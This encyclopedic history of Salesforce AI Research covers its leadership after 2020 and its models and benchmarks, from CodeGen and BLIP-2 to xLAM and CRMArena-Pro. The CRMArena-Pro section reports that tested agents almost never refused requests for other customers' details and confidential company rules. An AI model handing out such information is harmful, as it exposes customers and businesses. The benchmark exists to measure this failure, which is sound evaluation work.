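# Salesforce AI Research under Silvio Savarese and Caiming Xiong

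## The change of leadership and name after 2020

Salesforce AI Research is the artificial intelligence laboratory of Salesforce, an American business-software company. Salesforce started the lab, originally called Salesforce Research, in 2016 under Richard Socher, whose start-up the company had bought that spring. Socher left in 2020. Silvio Savarese, a Stanford professor who worked on computer vision and robotics, became chief scientist in April 2021. Caiming Xiong, who had come with Socher's start-up, ran research and applied AI alongside him until early 2026.

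### Why Salesforce had a laboratory

Salesforce's main product is customer relationship management (CRM) software, which businesses use to keep customer records and run their sales, service and marketing. The software collects data on who bought, who complained and who stopped answering, and much of its value lies in predicting what those people will do next. In an article by Salesforce (2023), Xiong called the company "an amazing testbed for enterprise AI", since thousands of businesses use its software and store their data in it.

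On 4 April 2016 Salesforce announced that it had bought MetaMind, which Socher had founded two years earlier to sell deep learning (neural networks with many layers) for sorting and interpreting images and text. Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, and the venture firm Khosla Ventures had provided MetaMind's $8 million of funding, according to Demand Gen Report's *Salesforce Acquires Machine Learning Startup MetaMind* (2016). The companies did not disclose the price. MetaMind's own service closed to non-paying users in May and to monthly subscribers in June, according to Fortune (2016).

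Salesforce (2016) announced the laboratory on 19 September 2016 as a new group called Salesforce Research, in the same release that launched Einstein, its brand for AI features across its products. The first Einstein features were modest. BetaNews' *Salesforce launches Einstein AI platform* lists scores for sales leads, image search on social networks, personalised product lists for online shops and suggested replies to support tickets. Socher's group was to study deep learning, computer vision and natural language processing, with the stated aim of improving Salesforce's products. He would not give its size, but said some of the company's 174 data scientists would join.

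The laboratory did not invent Einstein, or at least not entirely. Salesforce researchers built the prototype in 2015, in a basement under a furniture store in Palo Alto, according to an early 2021 VentureBeat profile of the lab. By November 2020, Einstein was making more than 80 billion predictions a day.

### Socher's exit and the gap

Socher announced on 13 July 2020 that he was leaving to start a company, which became the search engine You.com. He said he would stay on as an adviser. A Salesforce spokesperson told VentureBeat that Socher had been "instrumental in starting Salesforce on its AI journey", but did not give a leaving date or name a successor. According to VentureBeat's conference biography, Socher led fundamental research, applied research, product incubation, CRM search, customer service automation and an AI platform shared between products.

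Savarese arrived nine months later, and it is not publicly clear who ran the lab in between. For its early-2021 profile, VentureBeat interviewed Marco Casalaina (general manager of Einstein), Andre Esteva (the lab's head of medical AI) and Socher (by then "scientist emeritus"), but it named no head of the lab. Xiong would have been an obvious stand-in, given his seniority, but there is no evidence that he formally held the post.

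### Savarese, Xiong and the Singapore lab

Savarese came to Salesforce after a long academic career and some experience in industry. He was at the University of Michigan from 2008 to 2013 and then at Stanford, where he had tenure from 2017 and stayed on as an adjunct professor after April 2021, according to *Dr. Silvio Savarese*, a biography published by Sea, an internet company on whose board he sits. He directed a Stanford AI centre backed by Toyota from 2016 to 2018 and then, according to The Org's *Silvio Savarese*, spent two years as co-founder and chief scientist of Aibee, a start-up applying AI to particular industries.

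His research began with how people see. In the Salesforce interview *‘We’re Interested in Huge Leaps’* (2022), he described moving from recognising the objects in a photograph to predicting what the people in it are doing and what they intend, which led him to language. His example was a machine that sees people eating and works out from data and cultural context that they are having Christmas dinner.

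Savarese said he left full-time academia because he wanted to work on things that change people's lives, and at Salesforce research could go into products that customers use immediately. He also said that major advances in AI now took "a lot of computing resources and enterprise-level data". He gave these reasons in the company's newsroom eighteen months after he was hired, which may have shaped his account. Still, the second reason is more telling because it concerns what a university could not give him. Juan Carlos Niebles, another Stanford vision researcher, also moved to Salesforce in 2021, as a research director. He had been associate director of research at the same Toyota centre, according to Salesforce's *Juan Carlos Niebles*.

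Xiong joined MetaMind after a doctorate at Buffalo and postdoctoral work at UCLA on recognising actions in video and on human-robot interaction, and then rose at Salesforce from director to senior director to vice president, according to The Org's *Caiming Xiong*. The publication list on his home page includes papers written with Socher from 2016 onwards, on question answering, summarisation, speech recognition and many other topics. By September 2023 he was Vice President of AI Research and Applied AI. A later author page, Salesforce's *Caiming Xiong*, lists him as a senior vice president.

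On paper, the two men's work divided fairly cleanly. Savarese led the research organisation and set its scientific direction and long-term strategy. Salesforce's *Silvio Savarese* lists the areas under him as AI for CRM, trust, developer productivity and operational efficiency. Xiong, whose title covered both research and its application, built what The Org calls "a practical pipeline" between research and product teams, and lectured on the subject in *Bringing Research Models into Production*. This division comes from official and professional biographies, which tend to simplify jobs and don't explain how the two men set priorities together. Both men were also credited on research papers.

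Savarese also took over a second site, in Singapore. Socher had announced it in a Salesforce post in March 2019 as the laboratory's first hub outside Palo Alto (Salesforce, 2019). Steven Hoi, an associate professor at Singapore Management University with more than 200 publications, left the university to run the site as managing director of Salesforce Research Asia. In a May 2019 article for the university by Juliana Chan, Hoi said that many industrial labs in Singapore were more focused on software development, while his would be "very research-intensive". The lab would publish its findings in journals and at conferences, and also use them in the CRM products. Salesforce also committed to helping train up to 100 postgraduates over three years at three Singapore universities, with the first starting that August. The site worked with the rest of the laboratory, and Hoi and Xiong wrote several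 papers together in 2020 and 2021.

### Pure and applied research

Casalaina told VentureBeat that most of the lab's work was either "pure" or "applied". Applied research had a clear business motive and use, while pure research had no immediate bearing on what Salesforce or its customers did.

Speech was the busiest applied field in early 2021. The pandemic had sent call-centre staff home, and some companies were using AI to fill the gaps in service. The lab was working on software to find moments in finished calls that agents could learn from, and on tools to escalate calls automatically, wrap them up and fill in the customer record from what was said.

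Casalaina's example of pure research was the AI Economist, a system for designing tax policy by simulation. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) built a small simulated world whose inhabitants gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses for income. Each inhabitant is a program that learns by reinforcement learning, which means it uses trial and error to increase a reward. Another program, the planner, sets the tax rate for each income bracket and learns which rates best serve a chosen social goal, such as equality multiplied by productivity. The planner has data on the inhabitants' incomes and possessions but not their skills. Training both kinds of program at once is difficult because a change in tax rates alters which behaviour is most rewarding for the inhabitants, and their new behaviour then alters which rates best serve the planner's goal.

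The learned taxes improved the trade-off between equality and productivity by 16% over a schedule from the Saez framework, a standard approach in the economics of taxation. They remained effective when the inhabitants learned to shift income between tax periods to pay less. When human participants hired online played for money, the AI policy only roughly matched the Saez schedule on the same trade-off, but it did better on a measure that gives more weight to the poor. Zheng and colleagues said they had no "corporate or commercial applications in mind".

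ReceptorNet, which the lab released in December 2020, had even less to do with customer records. Oncologists choose a breast cancer treatment partly based on whether the tumour's cells carry hormone receptors, and the usual test needs a special stain and a pathologist to read it. The lab and clinicians at the University of Southern California trained a model on several thousand slides to infer whether the cells carry these receptors from a cheaper, more common stain. VentureBeat reported that the model was 92% accurate and that Salesforce said it had found no difference in performance by age, race or geography.

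### Language models before Savarese

The laboratory's later reputation rests largely on generative models, but its work on them began before the new leadership. Salesforce dates the start of its work on large language models to 2018. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, which lets it write, answer questions or produce code.

In June of that year, McCann, Keskar and colleagues (2018), in *The Natural Language Decathlon*, usually shortened to decaNLP, tried to make one model do ten language tasks that researchers normally gave to ten models. They turned each task into a question about a passage. Translation became "What is the translation from English to German?", followed by the text. The model then wrote its answer word by word, copying from the passage or the question or drawing on a limited vocabulary. Each task was worth up to 100 points. The joint model scored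 571.7, slightly below the combined total of about 586 for ten copies trained separately. Some tasks suffered much more, with the translation score falling from 25.5 to 13.7. But the joint model scored 34.7 on extracting kinds of facts that were not in its training data, more than double the specialist's 15.6. Xiong and Socher were co-authors.

CTRL, a year later, was a language model in the present sense, with 1.63 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and 140 gigabytes of training text. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, wanted users to be able to steer what such a model writes. An ordinary language model learns the probability of each word $x_i$ given the words before it. CTRL also conditions every prediction on a control code $c$, a label at the head of the text:

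$$p(x \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_{<i}, c)$$

The codes were based on the source of the text, such as Wikipedia, Amazon reviews or a particular forum. Given the opening "My neighbor is", the model wrote a complaint about a jerk next door under the code "Relationships" and about a threatened lawsuit over a swimming pool under "Legal". Keskar and colleagues released the full-sized model for anyone to download, so the lab's practice of open release also predates Savarese. Xiong was a co-author of this paper too.

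In *ProGen*, Madani, McCann and colleagues (2020) then applied the same approach to proteins, which are chains of amino acids. They treated each chain as a sentence and the protein's known properties, such as its function or the organism it comes from, as the control codes. They trained a model of 1.2 billion parameters on about 280 million proteins, starting from the trained parameters of CTRL, which had learned from English and other human text, because this made early training more stable. A model's perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options it is choosing between at each step. Random guessing among the 25 amino-acid symbols gives a perplexity of 25, while ProGen reached 8.56 overall and 13.34 on protein families left out of its training. The 2020 tests all ran on computers, and it was not yet known whether the proteins would work in a test tube.

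### What became of the pure research

The projects continued after Savarese arrived, but some fared better than others. Two more papers on the AI Economist appeared in August 2021. In *The AI Economist* (2021), Zheng, Trott, Srinivasa, Parkes and Socher reported gains over the Saez tax of more than 12% in a world of four agents and 8.6% in a world of ten. Socher had left Salesforce a year earlier. *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021) warned that it was a proof of concept and did not endorse using the learned policies in actual policymaking.

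The protein work lasted longer. In *ProGen2*, Nijkamp, Ruffolo and colleagues (2022) scaled ProGen up to 6.4 billion parameters and released the models and code. Ali Madani, who had led the first ProGen, was still at the lab then. Erik Nijkamp, who co-led the second, also worked on CodeGen, the lab's family of code-writing models. In October 2023, Ben Krause reported on the Salesforce Research blog that the team had used ProGen to design antibodies against a protein involved in autoimmune disease, and that the antibodies bound tightly to it in laboratory tests.

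That was the only protein headline on the blog between April 2023 and October 2024, and no headline concerned tax policy or medical imaging. The rest were mostly about language and image models, code, agents and the running of computer systems. When Salesforce asked Savarese in 2022 what his team had contributed to the company, he named a tool for spotting system failures, CodeGen and automatic summaries. The question was likely to draw practical answers, but his reply and the blog together suggest that pure research outside language and vision shrank under him, and that the longest-lasting line of that research was built on a language model.

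### From Salesforce Research to Salesforce AI Research

The laboratory's name changed more slowly than its leadership, and Salesforce does not seem to have announced the new name. Socher's 2019 post on Singapore already uses "Salesforce AI research team", where the lowercase "r" makes the phrase more a description than a name, and later uses "Salesforce Research". Salesforce also used the shorter name for the team that surveys consumers and businesses, as in *A Year of Change* (2020), which summarizes a year of polling nearly 80,000 people. Salesforce may have added "AI" partly to avoid confusion between the two teams, though no statement from the company gives a reason.

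In August 2021 the lab's blog still had a web address under the Einstein brand. By October 2022 Salesforce was linking to a site named for Salesforce AI Research and using that name for the organisation Savarese had joined. The older name, Salesforce Research, remained in use. The ProGen2 team signed as Salesforce Research in June 2022, and Rose (2022), in *Summer 2022 Salesforce Research Roundup*, wrote of "Salesforce AI researchers" under a heading with the older name. In August 2024 a post on the blog credited a new model to Salesforce AI Research, while the blog was still headed Salesforce Research. Salesforce's biography *Silvio Savarese* calls him chief scientist of Salesforce AI Research in the title line and of Salesforce Research in the sentence below.

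## Generative models and open releases, 2021–2023

In its first years under Savarese, the laboratory built models that wrote code, answered questions about images and read long documents, and it let anyone download most of them. CodeGen, BLIP-2 and XGen-7B are the best documented, though newer models have long since outscored them. Salesforce also changed its release terms, and by 2024 it was withholding commercial rights that it had granted two years earlier.

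### CodeGen

When CodeGen appeared in March 2022, the leading code-writing model was OpenAI's Codex, which outsiders could use but not download. Nijkamp, Pang and colleagues (2022) built CodeGen to give other researchers a comparable model to study. They trained it in four sizes, from 350 million to 16.1 billion parameters, and took most of their settings from OpenAI's GPT-3 because they lacked the computing power to tune their own.

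Salesforce trained the models in three stages, each starting from the parameters produced by the previous one. The first stage used the Pile, a public collection of mostly English text containing more than 350 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). The second used about 119 billion tokens of code in six programming languages, and the third used 71.7 billion tokens of Python from GitHub.

The team trained the models only to predict the next token, never explicitly on pairs of requests and programs. Nijkamp and colleagues think the models learned to follow requests because programmers often write a comment in English above the code it describes. Many comments are missing or wrong, so the researchers suspect that learning from comments took large models and a lot of data.

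The main test was HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems. Each one describes a function, and the model's code counts as correct only if it passes every test. The score, pass@$k$, is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts works:

$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of programs the model wrote for a problem (200), $c$ is the number that passed, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all problems. The fraction is the chance that $k$ programs picked at random all fail.

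CodeGen's largest model solved 14.2% of HumanEval problems on the first attempt after training on the Pile, 18.3% after further training on code in six languages, and 29.3% after more training on Python. The final score was slightly above the 28.8% of the 12-billion-parameter Codex that OpenAI described in 2021, but a newer version of Codex, code-davinci-002, reached 47.0%. By 2024 the best models solved more than 90% of the problems, so HumanEval scores were no longer useful for comparing them.

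The more original part of the paper was multi-turn program synthesis, in which a user asks for a program one step at a time. At each turn the model receives all the earlier requests, the code it wrote for them and the new request. One of the paper's problems is to find which strings in a list contain a digit. Below is the code from the 16.1-billion model, with the four requests shortened and written as comments:

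```python
# Turn 1: make a list, lst1, from 'abc' and 'abc10'
lst1 = ['abc', 'abc10']

# Turn 2: write a function that tests a string for digits
def num_in_str(s):
    return any(i.isdigit() for i in s)

# Turn 3: use it to collect the matching strings in lst2
lst2 = [i for i in lst1 if num_in_str(i)]

# Turn 4: print the result
print(lst2)
```

The program prints `['abc10']`, which is correct. The 2.7-billion model's function checked only the first character of each string, so it missed the digits at the end. But the larger model was not always better. In a problem about reversing digits, it stored 100 as a number instead of the requested string, and the program failed at the next step.

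Four authors wrote 115 such problems, each with at least three turns. The largest model's programs passed 47.3% of the time, compared with 38.7% when the team merged all the turns into one request. Splitting easy problems into turns did not help the two larger models. OpenAI's models scored between 55% and 60%.

### BLIP-2

The laboratory's BLIP (2022) captioned and searched images. Training it meant adjusting all of its 583 million parameters, an approach that became very expensive for larger systems. DeepMind's Flamingo kept an existing language model but added new layers inside it, which meant training 10.2 billion parameters on billions of pairs of images and text.

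In *BLIP-2*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) connected an existing image encoder, which turns a picture into lists of numbers, to an existing language model. They kept the parameters of both fixed and trained only a small network between them, the Querying Transformer or Q-Former, which has 188 million parameters. Savarese and Steven Hoi of the Singapore site were co-authors.

The Q-Former has 32 "queries", each a list of 768 numbers adjusted during training. The queries draw information from the encoder's output, which for one encoder was 257 lists of 1,024 numbers. The language model receives only the 32 lists, which hold about a tenth as much data, so the Q-Former has to learn which parts of the picture matter for text.

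The team trained the Q-Former in two stages. In the first, without the language model, the Q-Former learned from images and captions to pick out the right caption for an image, write a caption from what the queries had extracted, and judge whether an image and a caption belonged together. In the second, the team attached the frozen language model. An extra layer converted the 32 lists to the size of the model's word inputs and put them in front of the text. The Q-Former learned to produce lists that led the model to the right words.

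The largest version of BLIP-2 scored 65.0% on VQAv2, a test of questions about photographs, without training on it. Flamingo scored 56.3% with 54 times as many trained parameters. Training BLIP-2 took less than nine days on a single machine with 16 Nvidia A100 chips.

The saving applied only to training. The complete system still had 12.1 billion parameters, nearly all of which other organisations had already trained. Results also depended heavily on the choice of frozen language model. With the same image encoder, BLIP-2 scored 63.0% using a version of Google's FlanT5, which had been trained to follow instructions, and 52.6% using a larger model from Meta's OPT family, which had not. Flamingo still scored higher on a test that requires outside knowledge, with 50.6% to BLIP-2's 45.9%. Li and colleagues suggested that this was because Flamingo's much larger language model contained more knowledge.

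Google reported 77.8% on VQAv2 for Gemini Ultra in December 2023, so BLIP-2's record lasted less than a year. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a survey of vision-language models, still presents BLIP-2's design of two frozen models connected by a trained bridge as a template. Salesforce's BLIP-3 (2024), however, replaced that bridge, the Q-Former, with a different component.

### XGen-7B

XGen-7B was a general-purpose language model with seven billion parameters, small enough to run cheaply. Most open models of the time were trained on passages of at most 2,048 tokens, while XGen-7B's limit was 8,192. In *XGen-7B Technical Report*, Nijkamp, Xie and colleagues (2023) gave a business reason for the longer context: it lets a model use customer documents that were not in its training data.

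The first 1.37 trillion tokens of training data were 95% ordinary text and 5% code, including code in Apex, Salesforce's programming language. For the last 110 billion tokens, the team raised the share of code to about half. Because a model compares each token in a passage with the others, the computation grows with the square of the passage's length. The team therefore trained on 2,000-token passages for 800 billion tokens, on 4,000-token passages for another 400 billion, and on 8,000-token passages only for the last 300 billion. Salesforce's *Long Sequence Modeling with XGen* put the cost of training at $150,000 per trillion tokens.

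The table compares XGen with other open models of its size. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%. In HellaSwag, a model picks the most sensible ending to a short passage.

| Model | MMLU, five examples given (%) | HumanEval, first attempt (%) | HellaSwag (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGen-7B | 36.3 | 14.2 | 74.2 |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1 | 10.4 | 76.2 |
| MPT-7B | 26.7 | 15.9 | 76.1 |
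| Falcon-7B | 26.9 | 0 | 76.4 |

XGen performed about as well as Meta's LLaMA but well below the best closed models. GPT-4 had scored 86.4% on MMLU in March 2023, before XGen came out.

One test of XGen on long documents used ROUGE, which measures how many words a summary shares with a human-written one. On television transcripts, a version fine-tuned to follow instructions scored 29.3, and the best rival scored 18.9. The team had included about 1,500 examples from a dataset for the same task in that version's fine-tuning data. A second version, with the same 8,192-token limit but without those examples, scored 9.0, below every rival. The fine-tuning data therefore probably explains much of the first version's lead, which makes the result weaker evidence that XGen handles long documents well. On meeting transcripts, the second version scored 25.6 and its best rival scored 19.0, so the longer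 context may have helped. Salesforce acknowledged that the models were "not strictly comparable", since they had learned from different instructions.

Salesforce's later xGen-small models, with four and nine billion parameters, could process 128,000 tokens, 16 times as many as XGen (Nijkamp, Pang and colleagues, 2025, *xGen-small Technical Report*).

### The licences

The table below compares these three releases with xLAM, the laboratory's 2024 family of models for function calling (producing commands that other software executes).

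| Release | Published | Commercial use of the weights | Warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen (2022) | Weights, training code, multi-turn benchmark | Yes (BSD 3-Clause) | Not for applications until someone has dealt with unsafe code; later, "research purposes only" |
| BLIP-2 (2023) | Weights, code | Yes (MIT) | Not for direct use in applications; later, "research purposes only" |
| XGen-7B (2023) | Weights, code | Base models yes (Apache 2.0); instruction-tuned models no | Bias, toxicity, invented facts |
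| xLAM (2024) | Weights, code, some training data | No (CC BY-NC 4.0) | Research only |

The CodeGen team included its own warnings in the original paper. Hugging Face, which hosts BLIP-2, wrote the description in *BLIP-2, Flan T5-xl, pre-trained only* because the model's team had not written one. The "research purposes only" notice came later. It now appears in Salesforce's *CodeGen (CodeGen-Mono 16B)*, and ScanCode LicenseDB catalogues the same text as *Salesforce AI Ethics Disclaimer 2025*. Salesforce kept CodeGen's BSD licence, which permits commercial use, so the notice works more like a disclaimer of responsibility than a ban, though a cautious company lawyer might interpret it differently.

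Salesforce's releases do not clearly show that the lab became less open as its models came closer to products. XGen is consistent with such a trend, since only the instruction-tuned versions, which were more useful, were closed to commercial use. But their training data included answers written by OpenAI's models, and OpenAI's terms restrict using such answers to build competitors, which could explain the limit just as well. CodeGen2.5, a seven-billion-parameter successor to CodeGen, is a counterexample. In 2023 Salesforce described it as a step "towards productization" and reported that it matched the old 16-billion-parameter model, but still released it under Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use. The only notable caution, in Salesforce's *codegen25 7b multi P*, was that the model might reproduce its training code word for word, in which case the original author's licence could apply.

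### Forecasting models after 2023

The laboratory worked on forecasting throughout the period, and this work had little to do with chatbots or agents. It began with *Merlion* (2021), an open-source library for predicting time series (measurements taken at regular intervals, such as hourly server load) and detecting anomalies in them. Users could also simulate how a model would perform in live use, with regular retraining.

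In February 2024, Moirai applied the approach of large language models to the same problem. Forecasters usually train a new model for each kind of series. *Unified Training of Universal Time Series Forecasting Transformers* (2024) describes a single model, in sizes from 14 million to 311 million parameters, that was trained on 27 billion observations from nine domains and could forecast series it had never trained on. It gives a probability distribution over future values instead of a single figure. In the paper's tests, it matched or beat models trained specifically on each dataset. The team promised to make the weights, data and software "fully open sourced". Anyone can download the weights, but Salesforce's pages on Hugging Face list them under the same non-commercial licence as xLAM.

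*GIFT-Eval* (2024) gave researchers a common test for forecasting models, with scores for 17 existing methods and a training set that did not overlap with the test data. *Moirai 2.0* followed in 2025. *Introducing GIFT-Eval-CTX* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 9 November 2026) announced another open-source benchmark, with 10,000 tasks in areas such as energy, retail and weather. It measures whether a system can use advance knowledge, such as a planned promotion or a coming heatwave. Such context reduced the error of the language model GPT-5.6 Sol by 40.7% and that of Claude Opus 4.8 by 29.6%. The lab's MoiraiAgent, which combines a language model with forecasting models and code, had an error 36.3% lower than the best system that used only past data.

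A real planner should expect smaller gains. The team's software produced the context from what actually happened, including the range of the future values, and the team chose periods in which ordinary forecasting models had failed. The benchmark therefore tests how well a system uses reliable hints, and the 36.3% figure comes from comparing a system that had them with one that did not.

The lab kept publishing, but from 2024 it was more reluctant to let other businesses use its models for free. This applied to both Moirai and xLAM, so a change in general policy seems more likely than a rule about models close to products. Salesforce has not publicly explained the change.

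### From the laboratory into products

Savarese told Salesforce in 2022 that his team's job was partly to create "building blocks that can be deployed into products". The evidence that the team did this varies a lot between projects.

CodeGen has the clearest path from research to product. In 2022 Savarese mentioned only internal beta testers, but Salesforce's developer documentation later named CodeGen as the model behind Einstein for Developers, an assistant that helped customers write Apex and other code. The documentation is also a company source, but it describes a specific tool that customers could install. It does not show how much they used the tool or how much time it saved them.

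Savarese said that engineering teams used the Merlion library to keep Salesforce's systems available and to detect likely failures. The library suits that work, but he gave no figures for outages caught or avoided.

The lab's summarisation research is even harder to trace into Salesforce's products. Savarese described research on summaries that answer a reader's particular question, and in 2023 Salesforce began selling software that drafted replies for service staff and summarised their finished cases. These features were part of a series of generative products that started with Einstein GPT in March and continued in September with Einstein Copilot, a conversational assistant. Einstein GPT could use OpenAI's models as well as Salesforce's own, so the summary features may not have used the lab's research.

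In June 2023, Salesforce announced the Einstein Trust Layer, which was meant to make it safe to send customer data to language models. It adds relevant customer records to a request, replaces sensitive details such as names with placeholders, and sends the result to the model. Outside providers such as OpenAI agree not to keep the data or train on it. When the answer comes back, the software restores the hidden details, scores the text for toxicity and keeps a record for auditors. According to Salesforce's product documentation, the laboratory developed the toxicity-scoring model, which is used alongside a simple profanity filter. Most of the other protections are contracts, access rules and conventional software.

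## The turn to business agents, 2023–2025

As Salesforce added generative features to its products, Savarese was already arguing for agents, which are language models that carry out a task over several steps by using software tools. He called the models behind them "large action models". Besides drafting an apology to a customer, as an ordinary language model can, a large action model could look up the order, issue the refund and update the customer's record. In *What Are Large Action Models (LAMs)?*, Savarese described the change as comparable to any that AI had seen in the previous decade. He argued that language models had automated the writing of text, and that large action models "may soon make it possible to automate entire processes".

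In a September 2024 post quoted in Morrison's *Large action models and the promise of true agency*, Savarese also distinguished assistants from agents. An assistant works for one person, while an agent is "built to be shared (and scaled)" across a team or an organisation. The distinction suits Salesforce, which sells software to whole departments.

Salesforce made the more testable claim that a model built only to use tools could be smaller than a general chatbot and still use them better (SiliconANGLE, 2024). The laboratory's evidence was its xLAM models, which it trained largely on synthetic data.

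### APIGen and xLAM

Agents act through function calls. Training a model to write them takes many examples of requests paired with correct calls, and public datasets were full of mistakes, such as calls to functions that did not exist. *APIGen* (Liu, Hoang and colleagues, 2024) used the fact that software can run a function call, which makes the call much easier to check than a chat reply.

The team collected 3,673 working functions, nearly all of them public web services. To make a new example, APIGen picks one or more functions, adds a few existing examples, and asks a language model to write a request and the calls that would answer it. The functions did not come from Salesforce's own software, so the CRM example below is invented. Suppose that a function called `count_cases` takes a customer's name and a status, and that the model writes this:

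```json
{
  "query": "How many open cases do Acme and Birch have?",
  "answer": [
    {"name": "count_cases",
     "arguments": {"account": "Acme", "status": "open"}},
    {"name": "count_cases",
     "arguments": {"account": "Birch", "status": "open"}}
  ]
}
```

APIGen then checks the example in three steps:

1. **Format.** A program confirms that it can read the text and that the function and its arguments exist. A call to `count_tickets` would fail here.
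2. **Execution.** The system runs both calls. If the model had written "unresolved" as the status and the function did not accept that word, the call would return an error and APIGen would discard the example.
3. **Meaning.** Another language model compares the request with the calls and their results. A single call about Acme would run perfectly well but leave half the question unanswered, so the example should fail.

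Examples that pass all three checks go back into the pool as patterns for later ones. The last check is the least certain because it depends on a language model's judgement.

The team asked each of four language models for 40,000 examples. About 84% of those from DeepSeek-V2, the strongest of the four, passed every check, compared with 34% of those from the much smaller DeepSeek-Coder-33B. Liu and colleagues published about 60,000 examples from the two best generators. When they put rejected examples back into the training data, the models trained on it scored lower, and the smaller model's score fell further.

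In *xLAM*, Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2024) combined this synthetic data with cleaned-up public datasets and fine-tuned existing open models on the combined data. The table gives the models' results as of 3 September 2024 on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a public test with more than 2,200 cases.

| Model | Built on | Parameters | Accuracy (%) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xLAM-1b-fc-r | DeepSeek-Coder | 1.35 billion | 75.43 | 32 |
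| xLAM-7b-fc-r | DeepSeek-Coder | 6.91 billion | 80.18 | 17 |
| xLAM-7b-r | Mistral | 7.24 billion | 80.33 | 14 |
| xLAM-8x7b-r | Mixtral | 46.7 billion | 83.38 | 6 |
| xLAM-8x22b-r | Mixtral | 141 billion | 87.31 | 1 |

The training clearly helped. On an earlier version of the leaderboard, dated 15 June 2024, a seven-billion-parameter xLAM scored 85.65%, while the DeepSeek model it was built on scored 40.41%. The largest xLAM's first place in September is a little less impressive, because the runner-up, a version of GPT-4 that scored 85.79% overall, was better at simple calls (78.8% to 72.8%). xLAM made up the difference partly by being better at recognising when none of the available functions fitted the request (75.0% to 61.4%), a useful skill in an agent that can change records.

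Longer tasks were harder. The best xLAM model completed 41.4% of the tasks in WebShop, a simulated online shop, but this was more than any other model the team tested. On ToolQuery, which requires several lookups, xLAM scored 68.3% and GPT-4 scored 75.0%. A later version of xLAM added what Cybersecurity Dive describes as multi-turn tool calling, which lets an agent ask a clarifying question and change its plan after getting the answer.

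### CRMArena-Pro

The laboratory also needed to know whether agents could do office work. Because companies do not publish their customer records, it invented companies for the tests. The original CRMArena had nine customer-service tasks in a simulated business, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an overall score of 64.3 on Salesforce's *CRMArena Leaderboard*.

In *CRMArena-Pro*, Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2025) extended this to 19 tasks in service, sales and preparing price quotes. They used GPT-4o to generate the records of two companies, one selling to businesses (29,101 records) and one to consumers (54,569), and loaded them into working copies of Salesforce's software. An agent might have to route a support case or find the product on a quote that breaks company rules. It receives the whole request at once in the single-turn version. In the multi-turn version, another language model plays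 the user and reveals the details bit by bit, so the agent has to ask for what is missing.

The team tested nine models. The table shows the average percentage score across four kinds of skill.

| Model | Business sales, single-turn | Consumer sales, single-turn | Business sales, multi-turn | Consumer sales, multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.1 | 58.3 | 35.1 | 30.0 |
| o1 | 47.5 | 49.5 | 32.5 | 30.4 |
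| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41.9 | 46.7 | 30.1 | 23.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 33.1 | 36.5 | 26.9 | 23.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 32.6 | 37.5 | 23.7 | 14.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 28.7 | 26.5 | 21.0 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4o | 26.7 | 29.2 | 19.7 | 18.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.2 | 24.9 | 16.3 | 15.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 21.3 | 18.6 | 19.3 | 15.8 |

Huang and colleagues summarised this as a fall from about 58% to 35%, but the first figure comes from the consumer company and the second from the business one. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 58.3% to 30.0% at the consumer company and from 54.1% to 35.1% at the business one. The researchers read 20 of its failed conversations and found that the agent had not obtained all the information it needed in nine of them, and that the simulated user was at fault in one.

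Gemini 2.5 Pro scored at least 83% on single-turn tests of following a set workflow, but only about 35% on finding answers in long texts such as emails and call transcripts.

The agents were very poor at protecting confidential information. The team asked them for other customers' details, internal figures and confidential company rules, all of which they should have refused to give. With ordinary instructions, no model refused more than 3% of the time. Explicit instructions to protect such information raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's refusals from 0.4% to 24.2% in single-turn tests, but its score on two customer-facing tasks dropped from 38.8% to 33.1%. The effect on task scores varied between models, and Llama 4 Maverick's score rose. The refusal rates measure only how the models respond to such requests. A business can also limit which records an agent is able to open, and given these results,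 it should.

About two thirds of the professionals who tried the business version of CRMArena-Pro rated its simulated company realistic or highly realistic, and 62.3% said the same of the consumer version. In a later post about the benchmark, *Introducing eVerse*, Salesforce put the share of experts at 90% but did not say which study that came from, so the benchmark's own figures are safer to use.

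Models have improved a good deal since 2025, though it is hard to say by how much on this kind of work. Banerjee, Lan and Cao (2026) tested 16 systems on 555 multi-turn tasks in *CRM-Agent-Bench*, a newer Salesforce benchmark, and checked both their replies and the changes they made to the records. Scores ranged from 64.3% for GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model from 2025, to 83.6% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Since even a small, older model scored 64.3%, the new tasks are probably easier on average, and the gap between the two benchmarks probably overstates the progress. Customer support was still the weakest area, averaging 56.4%. On tasks with explicit prohibitions, the systems avoided the forbidden actions in 91.2% of trials but completed the whole job correctly in only 66.8%.

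### MCP-Universe and OSWorld

The agents in CRMArena-Pro searched a single company's database. Many agents also have to work with other companies' software, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in late 2024 for connecting models to outside tools and data. *MCP-Universe* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 231 tasks using 11 real MCP servers. These servers, which are programs that offer such tools, included ones for Google Maps, GitHub, Yahoo Finance and the 3D-design program Blender.

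Programs graded the results and fetched the current answer for facts that change, such as the price of a future flight. The team discarded any task that a model could do easily without the tools or solve consistently with them within five tries. The scores therefore reflect deliberately hard tasks, and an ordinary user's success rate would be higher.

GPT-5 scored highest of the 16 models at 43.7%, followed by Grok-4 at 33.3% and Claude 4.0 Sonnet at 29.4%. The best open model, GLM-4.5, scored 24.7%, and GPT-4o scored 15.6%. GPT-5 completed 67.5% of the financial tasks but only 30.3% of the code repository management tasks.

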